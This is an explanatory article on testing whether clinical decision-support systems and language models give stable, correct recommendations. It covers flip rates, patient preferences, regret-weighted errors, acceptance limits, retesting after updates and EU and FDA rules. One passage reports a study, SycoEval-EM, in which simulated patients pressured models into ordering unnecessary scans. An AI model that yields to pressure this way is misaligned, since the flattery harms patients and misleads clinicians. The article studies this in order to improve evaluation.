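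Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered each once. For 11 of the models, the median decision entropy was zero, meaning each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas. The physicians' median was 0.855 bits, which corresponds to an 18 to 7 split. The physicians' figure measures disagreement among 25 people rather than variation in one person's repeated answers, so a physician who answered ten times might also be consistent.

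Autonomy had the largest share of the four values in the priorities inferred from the physicians' combined choices, at 43.7%. For GPT-5.2, autonomy's share was 6.1% and beneficence's was 67.6%, while for Claude Opus 4.5, nonmaleficence's was 52.6%. Gemini 3 Pro was closest to the physicians. Every dilemma states the wishes of the patient or the person deciding for them, so a low share for autonomy suggests that a model's choices often go against those wishes when they conflict with another value. Individual physicians also varied widely, with shares for autonomy ranging from 16.7% to 81.3%.

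The exact shares are unreliable, however. When eight physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels and the researchers recalculated the shares, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The order of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable. Priorities can also change between versions of a model. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

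In the ValuePrism experiment most useful for stability testing, the researchers rewrote the sentences that expressed a value in the dilemmas. Some rewrites kept the meaning, and others reversed it so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B. Three models answered each version ten times. The flip rate was 3% when the text stayed the same, below 9% when it was reworded, and 23% when the meaning was reversed.

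Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to values more than to wording, and the contrast supports them. But the answer stayed the same in 77% of the trials in which a value-laden sentence was reversed. Some of those answers were probably right, because other considerations in the case may have outweighed the reversed one. Others may have been wrong because the advice should have changed. The researchers didn't specify which reversals should change the advice, so the 23% rate of change doesn't show how many of the unchanged answers were right. An evaluator could avoid this problem by using cases in which the patient's wish is the only thing in dispute.

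### When patients' own answers change

All these tests treat the patient's preferences as fixed, but people give different answers on different days. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their kidney choices twice in each session, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Answers changed less often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were more evenly divided.

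Their stability score measures how often a person gives their most common answer. The scores imply that two answers from the same person would disagree at most 11% to 32% of the time. Many of the flip rates for language models are in the same range, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The participants were also choosing between strangers. Patients deciding about their own care might answer more consistently because they have more reason to think it through, or less consistently because they are ill and frightened.

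Some people came to rely on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. If a patient thinks about the side effects for a week and decides that they matter more, the system's advice should follow the new preference, but it should not change just because the patient was tired when answering. Choices alone don't show which happened, so someone has to ask the patient about the change.

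A patient's stated preferences can vary between interviews, so an evaluator can elicit the weights twice and run the system with both sets. Suppose a patient counts harm 0.9 times as much as the standard weights in one interview and 1.4 times as much in the next. At 12% risk, the recommendation changes from "treat" to "do not treat", while at 40% it stays at "treat". The change at 12% occurs because the patient's answers are too imprecise to settle the decision, not because the system is faulty. A good system would show that the options are close and prompt another conversation with the patient.

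Small differences in how an interviewer asks can have the same effect. In the first of two studies of the ADHD system, patients rated 9.2 goals as critical on average. In the second, Baykova and colleagues asked patients to be more selective, and the average fell to between 4 and 5. The two studies had different patients, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop. Still, a system that uses only critical goals would have received much shorter lists in the second study.

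### Preferences and pressure

A patient's preferences change how much each outcome counts, but the facts still determine which option is best under those weights, so following preferences doesn't mean granting every request. Pressure, such as repeating a demand or threatening to complain, may change neither the weights nor the facts. SycoEval-EM tested this kind of influence, and its simulated patients talked models into ordering unnecessary scans.

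We can tell them apart by using the treatment rule to find what weights would make the requested option the best one. For a patient at 8% risk, treatment is best if the patient gives its benefit at least 1.28 times the standard weight, which many people might. At 1% risk, the benefit would need 11 times the standard weight. If an antibiotic does nothing for a viral infection, B is zero and no weight can justify prescribing it.

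An evaluator can build this into the test by crossing a stated preference with plain insistence at two levels of risk:

| Risk | What the patient says | Expected recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Would want treatment at any risk above 5% | Treat |
| 8% | Demands treatment three times, without giving a reason | Do not treat, and ask what worries the patient |
| 1% | Would want treatment at any risk above 5% | Do not treat |
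| 1% | Demands treatment three times, without giving a reason | Do not treat, and ask what worries the patient |

A system that recommends treatment in all four cases is yielding to requests, and one that refuses in all four is ignoring preferences. The question about worries matters because a patient who insists may have a strong preference they haven't explained. If the patient at 8% then describes a parent who died of the disease and says they are willing to put up with side effects, the advice can reasonably change.

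Refusing treatment is different from demanding it. A competent adult may refuse treatment even at 40% risk, where waiting is the best option only if harm is given a very high weight. The system can still advise treatment and explain why, but it should also recommend the best plan without treatment. Scoring that plan as a failure to stick to its recommendation would penalise the system for respecting a refusal.

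The sore-throat analysis raises a harder problem because overusing antibiotics also harms other people by increasing resistance. A patient can decide how much their own side effects matter, but not how much resistance should count for everyone else. The evaluator therefore needs to separate the patient's weights from those a clinic or health service sets, and vary only the patient's when testing whether a system respects preferences.

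## What stable and unstable recommendations show about reliability

A flip rate measures how often recommendations change, but not why they change or stay the same. Several different causes can produce the same rate. The table gives a follow-up test for each cause.

| Finding | Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | The recommendation is right | Compare it with outcomes or an independent reference | They agree |
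| Stable | The system repeats an error | The same comparison | They disagree |
| Stable | Everyone gets the same advice | Run patients at 1% and 60% risk | Both get the same recommendation |
| Stable | The system applies one fixed value judgement | Move a preference weight past the switching point | The advice stays the same |
| Unstable | The decision is close | Move the patient's risk well away from the threshold | The flips stop |
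| Unstable | The output varies at random | Repeat the unchanged case | Flips are just as common |
| Unstable | The system relies on an irrelevant cue | Change only that cue, with several runs per version | The share of runs recommending treatment shifts |
| Unstable | The case has really changed | Work out the best action from the new facts | It matches the new recommendation |

### Why a recommendation stays the same

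Repeating a question cannot show whether a consistent answer is correct. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked Gemma 2, a small open model, 200 exam-style questions in five wordings each. On 77 of them, the model chose the same wrong option all five times. Reordering the options would be a useful next step, since a model biased towards option B will keep choosing it however the question is worded.

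A system that gives everyone the same advice can look good on other measures too. Flores and colleagues point out that assigning every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for decisions. Near-constant systems are harder to spot. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, and one answered "yes" to 89.6% of them. They warn that a near-constant model rarely flips but has little clinical use. Evaluators should therefore report both a system's flip rate and how often it recommends each action.

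A test can reveal a system's fixed value judgement only if it varies patient preferences. A system with a built-in threshold of 10% gives good advice to the patient at 12% who gives benefit and harm the standard weights, but bad advice to the patient who counts harm double. The advice is equally stable in both cases. Language models can be this consistent even where doctors disagree, as most models were on the contested dilemmas in ValuePrism.

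A model can also give a stable, correct answer for a reason that will fail with the next patient. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested for this by asking six models to name the clinical findings behind their answers to 150 exam questions. They then deleted each finding from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The more consistently a model answered a question over ten runs, the less often deletions changed its answer (a rank correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that consistent answers may come from a stable shortcut.

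Two problems weaken that conclusion. If a note lists several clear signs of a heart attack, the remaining signs still support the diagnosis after one is deleted, so a sound answer should often stay the same. Random variation could also produce much of the correlation. If a model gives its usual answer in 70% of runs, two runs differ at least 42% of the time even when nothing is deleted, and each of those differences would count as an effect of the deletion. Evaluators could address these problems by running both versions of the note several times and deleting findings in combination.

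### Why a recommendation changes

If recommendations change more often when cases are edited than when unchanged cases are rerun, the evaluator can undo the edits one at a time until the original recommendation returns. The change depended on the last edit undone, and the evaluator can then judge whether that edit should have changed the recommendation.

When a recommendation changes because the decision was close, one of the other causes has usually contributed too. If an estimate moves by two percentage points for no good reason, the recommendation may change for a patient at 11% but will not for a patient at 40%, even though the fault is the same size in both. With a risk model, the evaluator can see this by comparing the estimates as well as the recommendations.

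A model's answer can also be unstable when the right decision for the patient is clear. The X-ray models compute one score for "yes" and one for "no" and give the answer with the higher score. Rewording the question shifts the scores slightly, which flips the answer if they were nearly equal. MedGemma-4B changed its answer to 74% of questions under at least one of about five rewordings. After Sadanandan and Behzadan trained it to be accurate and consistent, the figure fell to 13%. The X-rays and questions were the same before and after training, so most of the original flips came from the model rather than from hard-to-read images.

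The training raised accuracy from 78.7% to 91.4% on X-rays from a different source. On the source used for training, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.6%, a difference of about 8 questions out of 196, which could be chance. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a steadier version of a model is also more accurate. An evaluator also shouldn't rely on a model's own uncertainty to decide whether a case was a near-tie, because an independent risk estimate or a split among clinicians is better evidence.

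### What a flip costs

Once a flip turns out to be unwarranted, the treatment rule gives its cost. If t is the decision threshold, H/(B + H), the net value of treating can be rearranged:

pB − (1 − p)H = p(B + H) − H = (p − t) × (B + H)

A wrong choice in either direction loses the distance between the patient's probability and the decision threshold, multiplied by B + H. With B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 10%, so the loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 for the patient at 12% and 0.30 × 10 = 3, or 15 times as much, for a patient at 40%.

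When a system's advice varies between runs, the expected loss is the share of runs that give the wrong advice multiplied by this amount. If 45% of runs are wrong for the patient at 12% and 10% are wrong for the patient at 40%, the expected losses are 0.09 and 0.30, respectively. The patient at 40% is therefore worse off, despite getting the steadier recommendation.

Weighting flips by regret can therefore reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose systems A and B each advise on the same 100 patients, all of whom should receive treatment. Both systems recommend treatment for every patient based on the original notes, and then someone rewords the notes.

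| Risk of patients who wrongly lose treatment | Loss per patient | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.1 | 18 patients | 1 patient |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2 patients | 2 patients |
| 40% | 3.0 | None | 2 patients |
| **Flip rate** | | 20% | 5% |
| **Total regret** | | 3.8 | 8.1 |

System B flips a quarter as often but does more than twice as much harm. In a real test, some flips will also correct an earlier error and so reduce regret. Gains and losses should have separate totals, or a system that harms some patients and helps others by luck will appear to have no effect.

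Language models seldom give a risk estimate, so clinicians may have to grade changes in their answers by severity instead. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares 150 pairs of answers to patients' respiratory questions this way. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically inconsistent answers in 9 pairs, only one of which contained contradictory recommendations. For Grok 4.1, 23 pairs were inconsistent, including 5 with contradictory recommendations. ChatGPT-5.5 was more consistent on both measures, but most of the inconsistencies in either model were less severe than a contradiction.

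### When the risk is uncertain

All these losses depend on p, which nobody knows exactly. If p comes from the system under test, the calculation is circular, because the estimate that caused the flip also determines the size of the loss. The evaluator needs a risk estimate from another source, checked against patients' outcomes.

Even with a good risk estimate, the wrong choice can lose much more than the expected loss suggests. Suppose a patient's risk is equally likely to be 4% or 20%. The average is 12%, and because the net value of treating rises linearly with p, the expected loss from wrongly waiting is still 0.2. But waiting loses 1.0 if the risk is 20%, and treating loses 0.6 if it is 4%. Finding out which risk is correct would be worth 0.3, more than the 0.2 expected loss from the flip. Low regret in such a case is a reason to look for more information rather than dismiss the flip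 as harmless.

Errors in every patient's estimated probability can change which system looks better. If every patient in the table above were 5 percentage points more likely to have the condition than estimated, system A's total regret would rise to 13.8 and system B's to 10.6, making B the better system. Many flips near the threshold cause substantial regret if the estimates there are too low. Flores and colleagues average their cost-weighted scores over a range of plausible disease frequencies, and an evaluator could do the same with regret. If the ranking changes within that range, the test doesn't show which system is better.

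### When similar patients get different advice

A patient can object to a flipped recommendation even if such flips do little harm on average. Two people with the same risk and preferences have a reasonable claim to the same advice, and no doctor could justify treating one and not the other because their notes were worded differently.

The argument that either choice is acceptable near the threshold, and that doctors differ there too, is a better defence of random variation than of reliance on wording. Random variation gives both patients the same chance of treatment, while reliance on wording can disadvantage the same people every time. Suppose that in a group of 100 patients at 10.5% risk who write in a second language, 15 lose a recommendation to treat, compared with 3 in a similar group of native speakers. The regret is 0.75 in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Both totals are small,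 so regret alone would make the difference look trivial, even though patients in the first group are five times as likely to lose the recommendation. The evaluator should therefore also count flips by group and direction.

### Testing whether instability predicts error

If unstable recommendations are wrong more often, a hospital could send them to a clinician and rely more on the rest. One way to test this is to compare error rates between cases where the recommendation flips between two versions and cases where it stays the same. But when there are only two possible actions and the same one is right for both versions, a recommendation that flips is wrong in exactly one version. The error rate among flipped cases, averaged over both versions, is therefore always 50%, so the test can only show how often the stable recommendations are wrong.

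In the earlier audit of 200 cases, 24 recommendations flipped after rewording. Suppose 12 of those were wrong on the original notes, as were 11 of the 176 stable recommendations. Sending the 24 unstable cases to a clinician would leave an error rate of about 6% among the rest, compared with 11.5% across all 200. However, 11 of the 23 errors would go unreviewed because those recommendations were stable and so looked reliable.

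This kind of screening would not have worked with Gemma 2. Hariprasad's figures imply that the model was wrong on 61% of the questions it answered the same way across all five wordings, and on 59% of those where its answer changed.

A second test withholds the least stable or least certain cases in steps and tracks the error rate among the rest. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with the retrained X-ray model, using a measure of uncertainty from a single run. Withholding the least certain 20% of answers reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share of answers that flipped from 12.1% to 5.7%. This removed roughly 70% of the errors, although only about 30% of the withheld answers were wrong. A much stricter cut-off gave an error rate of 0.6% on X-rays not used to choose it, but the model then answered only 21% of questions.

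The same measure can work well for one model and badly for another. Before retraining, MedGemma-4B flipped on 74% of the questions but was wrong on only 21%, so at most 29% of the flipped questions can have had a wrong original answer. Reviewing all the flipped questions would have meant reviewing most of the model's answers.

Hard cases may cause both unstable recommendations and errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study outside medicine, found that four models were right more often on tasks they handled consistently. Among tasks of medium difficulty, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent tasks shrank to between 7 and 34 percentage points, with only 6 to 22 tasks in each group. Instability can still help a hospital decide which answers to check, whatever causes it. But if difficulty causes the errors, a developer will not remove them by forcing the model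 to give the same answer each time.

### What clinical studies have found

Studies disagree on whether more consistent models are also more accurate, so a hospital cannot use flip rates to tell which of two models is more accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, a study of electrocardiogram readings, the most accurate model was the least consistent, and the most consistent was the least accurate. Among the six models that Bolla and colleagues tested, more consistent models were generally more accurate, and MedGemma-27B had both the highest accuracy (87%) and the highest consistency. In Gourabathina and colleagues' test, however, MedGemma-27B was more consistent than GPT-4o but less accurate.

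*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models and found that the more consistent ones reproduced more of a set of mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The study measured consistency by asking each model to produce something, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and later to judge whether its output met the original request. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a model that scored 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake, after adjusting for its score on exam questions.

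But the comparison covers only ten models, and a model's consistency on a given concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a model that approves every input would also score as consistent. Their measure differs from variation across repeated runs, so the result does not mean that reducing random flips makes a model less safe.

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran three models 100 times per case with each of five prompts. They report no correlation between repeatability and diagnostic accuracy. One of their measures compares the meaning of whole answers, so two similar explanations can score as consistent even if they end in different diagnoses. Hard cases also do not always produce unstable answers. The models' answers varied less on 90 rare-disease cases than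 on exam questions, even though earlier specialist assessments had often failed to find a diagnosis in the rare-disease cases.

Agreement between runs can also overstate the chance that a recommendation is right. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to measure confidence in several models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and found them overconfident because their answers agreed far more often than their low accuracy justified. Smaller models were even more overconfident. If nine of ten runs recommend treatment, the chance that treatment is right may be well below 90%. A hospital can estimate the actual chance by checking how often past recommendations with that level of agreement were correct.

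Asking a second model is not necessarily an independent check either. In Bolla and colleagues' study, pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the findings they cited overlapped by only 9%. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) addresses the problem that models can agree on a wrong answer. Its method, ProbeGuard, uses the record of how several models reached their consensus to decide when to abstain, and limits the error rate among the answers it gives. Guarantees of this kind can fail when new patients differ from those used to set the limit.

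The evidence best supports using instability as a warning about individual answers from a system whose accuracy is already known. Even this use needs to be checked for each kind of decision. *Different Questions, Different Models* (2025) compared uncertainty estimates from ten models across 11 medical specialties. Reasoning models were generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but not in every specialty or for every type of question.

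### Doctors who kept following wrong advice

A stable error does more harm if users trust it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in 2026, describes two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. Labels attributed to an AI marked half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

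The labels were wrong in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect on recovery.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | Same for both labels |
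| Drug works: rated effectiveness, 0–100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | Same for both labels |
| Drug useless: rated effectiveness, 0–100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the labels saw less evidence against them. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients would do without the drug. This cannot fully explain why physicians believed the drug worked, because in the second experiment they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and still believed it worked for those patients.

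The first group of physicians also rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. These ratings did not predict how often a physician gave the drug or how strongly the labels influenced that choice. A hospital therefore has to look at what doctors do when the advice is wrong, rather than rely on asking whether they trust the system.

Every physician saw labels attributed to an AI, so the experiments do not show whether the same labels from a colleague would have had less influence. Hariprasad suggests that a doctor who rewords a question and keeps getting the same diagnosis may take the repetition for confidence. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested it because neither varied the AI's consistency.

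A randomized trial could test whether the stability of a wrong recommendation affects how often doctors accept it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one group of doctors received ChatGPT-4o's unmodified advice and another received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. A similar trial could show some doctors a wrong recommendation once, others the same recommendation in reply to three wordings of a question, and others three conflicting replies. If repetition makes doctors more likely to accept the error, a stable mistake harms patients more than an unstable one with the same calculated regret. The trial would also need cases with correct advice, because seeing conflicting replies might lead doctors to reject recommendations they should follow.

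## Setting acceptance limits and retesting a system in use

A hospital that tests a decision-support system needs to decide how many wrong changes in the recommendations it will accept. It should write these limits down before the first test, because a disappointing result can easily seem close enough afterwards.

Unwarranted changes and missed changes need separate limits. Suppose a test has 900 cases in which the advice should hold and 100 in which it should change. A system that makes 18 unwarranted changes and misses 30 warranted ones has an overall error rate of 4.8%. It would meet a 5% limit on total errors despite missing 30% of the changes it should have made.

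Serious errors need stricter limits. One way to set them is to choose the average loss per case that the hospital will tolerate and divide it by the loss from one error. With B = 9 and H = 1, a tolerance of 0.01 is equivalent to one unnecessary treatment per 100 cases, and it gives these limits:

| Error | Loss each time | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment wrongly dropped at 12% risk | 0.20 | 5% |
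| Treatment wrongly kept at 12% risk, for a patient who counts harm double | 0.68 | 1.5% |
| Treatment wrongly dropped at 40% risk | 3.0 | 0.33% |

The system passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With 200 cases and a 5% limit, three flips or fewer is a pass and 17 or more is a fail. In the earlier audit of 200 cases, rewording flipped 24 recommendations, so the system would fail at this limit. But rewording added only 7 percentage points to the variation from repetition, with an interval of 2 to 12, so the result would be inconclusive under a 5-point limit on the effect of rewording alone.

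The number of cases needed depends on how close the system is to the limit. A system with a true flip rate of 2% has about an 80% chance of passing a 5% limit with 330 cases, but one with a true rate of 4% needs about 3,500 for the same chance. To pass the 0.33% limit, a system would have to complete about 1,150 cases without an error. After an inconclusive result, the hospital can add cases, but it should fix the maximum number in advance, because adding cases until the system passes gives a bad system many chances to pass by luck.

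### A worked example: RISED

The preprint *RISED*, which the independent researcher Rohith Reddy Bellibatlu released in May 2026, uses the same three verdicts. Two of its five dimensions concern stability. For the first, "reliability", the evaluator makes several kinds of small change to the patients' data, and the average flip rate must be below 5%. The order of patients by estimated risk must also stay nearly the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 after each kind of change. For the second, "sensitivity", the evaluator moves the decision threshold between 10% and 90%, and no threshold in that range may change more than 10% of the original recommendations. The other three dimensions cover differences between patient groups, how well the estimates match clinical need, and practical matters such as speed.

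Bellibatlu's main demonstration used 10,000 simulated patients, 2,000 of them for testing. The model had an AUC of 0.961, which would normally look excellent, but it failed both stability dimensions. (The AUC itself means little, because Bellibatlu calculated the outcome from the same data the model received, with some noise added.)

| Change to the data | Recommendations that flipped |
|---|---|
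| Ages raised by 5% | 2.5% |
| Ages raised by 6% | 3.4% |
| Random noise, 5% | 9.8% |
| Random noise, 10% | 10.1% |
| Average | 6.4% (interval 5.8% to 7.0%) |

All four rank correlations were between 0.972 and 0.985, so the model passed that check while failing the one on flips.

The average depends on which changes the evaluator includes. It would be about 3% with only the two age changes, which passes, and about 10% with only the noise, which fails. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which patients were sampled but not for the choice of changes, as Bellibatlu acknowledges. Setting a separate limit for each kind of change would avoid this problem.

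These changes also alter the clinical facts. Raising a 70-year-old's age by 5% makes the patient 73.5, who may be at higher risk, so some of the flips could be correct responses to the new data. Bellibatlu recommends that hospitals use realistic changes instead, such as different units or diagnosis codes.

Little evidence supports the 5% limit. Bellibatlu borrowed it from an error tolerance used in validating prediction models and says that no rigorous study has tied a particular flip rate to clinical harm. With B = 9 and H = 1, wrongly dropping treatment for 5% of patients reduces net benefit by an average of 0.005 per patient if those who lose treatment all have an 11% risk, but by 0.15 if they all have a 40% risk. The verdict also depends on the exact limit. Bellibatlu reports that a limit of 7.5% would make the result inconclusive, but the whole interval is below 7.5%, so the model would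 pass under the preprint's rule.

A model can also have a low flip rate because it hardly ever recommends acting. On real records from 130 United States hospitals, a model predicting readmission had a flip rate of 0.04%, although its AUC was just 0.636. Probably few patients had estimates near the 50% threshold. A test for missed changes could identify such a model, but RISED does not include one.

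In the threshold-shift test, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% changed 19.9% of recommendations for the simulated patients. Lowering it to 45% changed 2.0%, and raising it to 55% changed 1.6%. The share of changed recommendations exceeded the 10% limit only at thresholds of 25% or lower and 80% or higher.

Failing this test is weak evidence of a fault. A hospital that lowers its threshold from 50% to 10% goes from weighting benefit and harm equally to giving benefit nine times as much weight, so many recommendations should change. The 19.9% is the share of patients with estimates between 10% and 50%. A model can pass only if few of its estimates fall in the middle of the range, so the test could reward overconfidence. Models failed it on all four of Bellibatlu's datasets, three of which were real.

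It would be more useful to test the thresholds a hospital might use. RISED also reports results for a narrower range of 30% to 70%, where the simulated model stays within the limit. But the biopsy and sepsis thresholds in the earlier examples were about 10% and 2.7%, well below that range.

### What to do when a system fails

The right response depends on what caused the failure, and every option has a cost.

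| Response | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the inputs, such as by converting every temperature to Celsius | The flips come from units, codes or formats | Staff have to maintain the conversions, and one mistake can affect every patient |
| Narrow the intended use | The errors are concentrated in one group or setting | Excluded patients lose the system's help, and staff have to enforce the limit |
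| Abstain | The system can identify its unreliable cases | Clinicians handle those cases without advice |
| Show the switching point | The decision is close | Clinicians need time to read it, and a wrong estimate stays wrong |
| Withdraw the system | The errors are serious and nothing else fixes them | Patients also lose its correct recommendations |

A different type of model may help too. On Bellibatlu's simulated patients, logistic regression had an average flip rate of 2.7% and a random forest 1.9%, both within the limit, and their AUCs were almost the same as the original model's. Switching models requires a new round of development and testing.

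To show the switching point for the patient at 12% risk, the screen could display the advice to treat and note that it would change if the risk were below 10% or if the patient gave harm more than 1.23 times its usual weight. Showing this requires an explicit estimate and threshold.

Bakumenko and colleagues suggest that developers measure how the error rate falls as the system answers fewer cases, and that clinicians then help choose the cut-off for abstaining. They also recommend fixed fallback rules for missing data. For example, a system that normally uses both notes and vital signs could use the vital signs alone when the notes are unavailable. A cut-off creates a new kind of flip, in which a small change to a case switches the system from giving advice to giving none, so the hospital should repeat the stability test after adding one.

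Withdrawing a system that fails its test makes sense only if patients would do better without it. Suppose the system's errors cause 3.8 units of regret per 100 patients, but clinicians' errors without it would cause 6. Withdrawing it would then add 2.2 units per 100 patients.

### Retesting after every change

A system that passed testing can behave differently after a new model version, an edited prompt or an upgrade to the record system. Running a new clinical trial after each change is rarely practical. Dorosan, Chen and colleagues note in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that trials and pilot projects can be too expensive and inflexible for systems that change often.

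A hospital can keep a fixed set of cases with agreed answers and rerun it after every change. The set should include cases near the threshold, cases where a changed input or preference should change the advice, and cases where an error would be dangerous. If an update flips 3% of recommendations, a set of 100 cases has about a 95% chance of showing at least one flip. If it flips 1%, the set needs about 300 cases for the same chance. With a language model, the hospital should run the old and new versions several times each, because the output can vary between runs on the same case.

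After a record-system upgrade, testers have to run the cases through the record system, because sending them straight to the model bypasses the part that changed. Outside providers may change their language models without notice, so the hospital should also run the cases on a schedule. Clinicians need to review the agreed answers when guidelines change. Keeping some cases hidden from the developer makes it harder to tune the system to the test.

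An update can improve average accuracy and still change the advice for individual patients. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using records of 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes from four public US datasets. Their logistic regression model classified each patient's week as high or low risk. A high-risk week had more than three episodes in which blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

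The study split each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four ways of updating the model. The ranges in the table come from separate analyses by patients' sex, age, and their carers' education and income. The last column measures disagreement between models trained on resampled versions of the same data.

| Update method | AUC | Disagreement (lower is better) |
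|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random subset of all earlier data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All earlier data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

Retraining on the latest batch was no better than leaving the model alone. Retraining on the random subset, which was about as large as one batch, gave better results, so the small amount of data cannot explain why the latest batch did badly. However, all of these models were weak, since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

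Bilionis and colleagues found that between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one retrained model to the next, so one update could change up to 70 predictions for 1,000 patients. They do not report how many of the flips corrected an error, which a hospital would need to know before accepting the update. They also found that, when trained on all earlier data, models with nearly the best accuracy disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. Choosing between similarly accurate models could therefore change more predictions than retraining does.

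Predictions were less stable for some groups. Among older patients, 4.2% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 1.3% of younger patients. The same was true of 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The difference between girls (5.2%) and boys (4.2%) is only about two patients if the sexes were evenly split. Figures for another measure, low agreement between resampled models, are inconsistent, with an average of 31.9% of patients affected in the text but 9% to 17% in the table. These results are a good reason to check flip rates by group, but they do not establish which groups are most at risk.

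Bilionis and colleagues also tested an abstention rule that withheld predictions for patients who looked least like those in the training data, up to about 5% of cases. It generally improved accuracy on the remaining cases, but not in every dataset or group. Patients from lower-income households were more likely to have predictions withheld for over 10% of their weeks (8.4%, compared with 5.3% for higher-income households). Boys were affected more than girls according to the paper's text, but less according to its table. A hospital that uses such a rule should track which patients get no recommendation. Because the rule detects only unusual patients, a typical patient right at the decision threshold would still get a recommendation.

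### Monitoring recommendations and overrides

Between retests, a hospital can track how often the system recommends each action. If it normally recommends treatment for 12% of 1,000 patients a month, the monthly figure would usually vary between about 10% and 14% by chance. A rise to 17% is unlikely to be chance and could come from a change in the patients, the records or the system. But the rate can stay the same if the system wrongly starts recommending treatment for some patients and wrongly stops recommending it for as many others, so monitoring cannot replace retesting on the fixed cases.

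The override rate, which is how often clinicians act against a recommendation, is another signal. A rise may mean that the advice has become worse, or that clinicians have adopted a new guideline before the system has been updated. A low rate does not prove that the advice is good, as the invented-disease experiments showed. The hospital should therefore also review a sample of accepted recommendations and ask clinicians to record a short reason for each override.

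Bakumenko and colleagues advise developers to prepare for monitoring before launch by having the system record its inputs, its predictions and patients' later outcomes. Before clinicians see advice from a new version, a hospital can use those records to run the version on last month's patients and count the recommendations that flip.

### What laws and reporting standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness but does not specify a stability test. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems need appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle and should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to publish a flip rate. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu leaves measurement methods to be developed and has the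 Commission encourage benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

The requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

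Those rules may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make medical-device law the main framework for such products. The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

In the United States, the FDA's January 2026 guidance covers which software counts as a medical device, not how to test its stability. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance treats single recommendations more leniently only when just one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. A preference test could help determine whether that condition is met, because if a reasonable change in what the patient wants should change the advice, more than one option is probably appropriate.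 The day after issuing the guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA accepts "predetermined change control plans", in which the manufacturer sets out updates in advance. According to *RISED*, manufacturers have to specify the tests for those updates, but the FDA does not prescribe the tests. Bilionis and colleagues cite research showing that few approved AI devices have any reported retraining after release.

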